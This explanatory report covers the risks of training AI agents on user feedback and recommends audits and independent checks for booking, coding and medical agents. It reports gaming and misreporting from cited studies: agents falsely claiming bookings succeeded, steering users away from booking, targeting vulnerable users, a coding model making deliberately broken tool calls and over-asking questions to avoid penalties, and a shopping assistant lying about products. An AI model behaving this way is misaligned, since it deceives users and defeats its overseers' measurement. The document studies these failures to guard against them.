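Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for *user* feedback can teach a model to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool call and tends to give bad feedback if the agent mentions the error. Over a few rounds of training, the agent learned to avoid this feedback by claiming that the booking had succeeded, by continuing to ask for details as if it hadn't yet tried, or by discouraging the user from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

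The researchers then used another model to filter out conversations containing harmful behaviour before they were used in training. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to catch because each message can look like ordinary advice. A judge of perceived error would probably miss it too, since a user who decides not to travel has no booking to complain about.

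In another scenario, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. If 2% of the 10,000 booking sessions came from employees who never check their calendars, the agent could lie in all 200 of those sessions, and a random audit of 400 threads would include only about eight of them. The team should therefore compare error rates between groups of users and read some of the threads that earned the highest rewards.

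These experiments show what training can produce under unfavourable conditions, but they don't measure how often it happens. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and chose situations where they expected trouble. They didn't test the method on real users.

### Training on live users

Companies have also measurably improved models by training them on feedback from real users. Cursor makes a code editor whose built-in coding agent runs on a model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

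In A/B tests, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, which is the closest published figure to a change in perceived error caused by training. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

Cursor doesn't give the original rates, the number of users or any margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 20% of conversations had contained a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would take the rate to about 19.4%. Each version would need about 31,000 conversations for the margin of error to be as small as that change. Cursor may well have that many, but the booking team would take months to collect them.

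The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to deliberately make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example with a broken call, so these failures went unpenalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

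Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tasks. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while a real user who is trying to get something done will object. In their view, each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken code, which a developer will often discover within the hour, but less so for errors that users can't see. It also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Cursor says it discovered the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring, not users' complaints.

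Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn more Love Reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and tried two weights for Love Reactions. Each version in the live test received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | Effect on the other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower helpfulness, lower safety |
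| 0.3 | +28% | Lower helpfulness, lower safety |

Only about 0.1% of messages initially received a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When the weight on hearts was too high, the model also began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The model that predicted hearts also tended to penalise correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. A booking agent trained on perceived error would similarly need a separate reward for following rules. Employees sometimes object when it declines to let a meeting run past 6 pm, and without that reward it would learn to allow such meetings.

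### What a training reward needs beside it

For training, the main reward should come from a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, wherever one exists. The booking agent can practise on requests with known answers, and a program can compare the resulting calendar with the request. Perceived error can then have a small weight, for outputs the program can't judge, such as draft agendas.

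The team also has to decide how to handle threads without a verdict. If training left out the single-exchange threads that LangChain's detector skips, the agent could avoid penalties by ending conversations quickly, much as Composer avoided them by making broken tool calls. Because the detector counts an admission of error as evidence, training on its verdicts would also discourage the agent from admitting mistakes.

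Asking for feedback later can remove some of the incentive to mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features. When customers gave feedback straight after the advice, their satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their purchases fell until they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, although neither did.

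When the simulated customers saw how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose. Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both for real participants in an online study. For the booking agent, the equivalent is to ask employees the day after the meeting. But feedback on a meeting booked for next month takes a month to arrive, and the agent may have changed several times by then.

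The team should keep one audit that it never uses as a reward or target for the agent. Training on perceived error has gone wrong if the perceived error rate falls while this audit finds as many wrong bookings as before. Earlier signs may include more clarifying questions, refusals or failed tool calls, and confirmations that get longer or more confident.

### Choosing measures for three agents

The booking team can rely on perceived error for visible details such as dates. A coding team also needs tests, because a developer can see that a program crashes but may not notice a security flaw. Tests have gaps, so the team also needs experts to review a sample of the code.

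Perceived error is hardest to use with a medical-information agent. Patients can tell whether an answer is confusing or misses the question, but usually not whether a dose is wrong. They may also object to correct advice, such as being told to see a doctor. Developers therefore have good reason to delay a release when perceived error is high, but they can't treat a low level as evidence that the answers are safe.

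| Agent and use | Stakes | Can users see the errors? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking: finding threads, alarms | Low: some wasted reading time | Dates and guests, yes; time zones, often not | Perceived error, plus a small random sample of unflagged threads |
| Booking: release | Medium: a fault affects every employee | As above | Perceived error and a calendar check, including the number of correct bookings |
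| Booking: training | High: the agent may learn to hide failures | As above | Calendar check as the main reward, with a small weight on perceived error |
| Coding: finding threads, alarms | Low to medium | Crashes, yes; security flaws and subtle bugs, often not | Perceived error and the share of edits that developers keep |
| Coding: release | High: faults can spread to other software | As above | Automated tests and blind expert review, with perceived error as a further check |
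| Coding: training | High | As above | Tests and kept edits, with a small weight on perceived error and a watch on questions and broken tool calls |
| Medical information: finding threads, alarms | High: a missed error can harm someone | Confusing answers, yes; wrong facts, rarely | Perceived error for clarity and clinicians' review of random threads for accuracy |
| Medical information: release | Very high | As above | Clinicians' error count; perceived error can delay a release but not justify one |
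| Medical information: training | Very high | As above | Clinicians' judgements as the reward, with perceived error only for monitoring |
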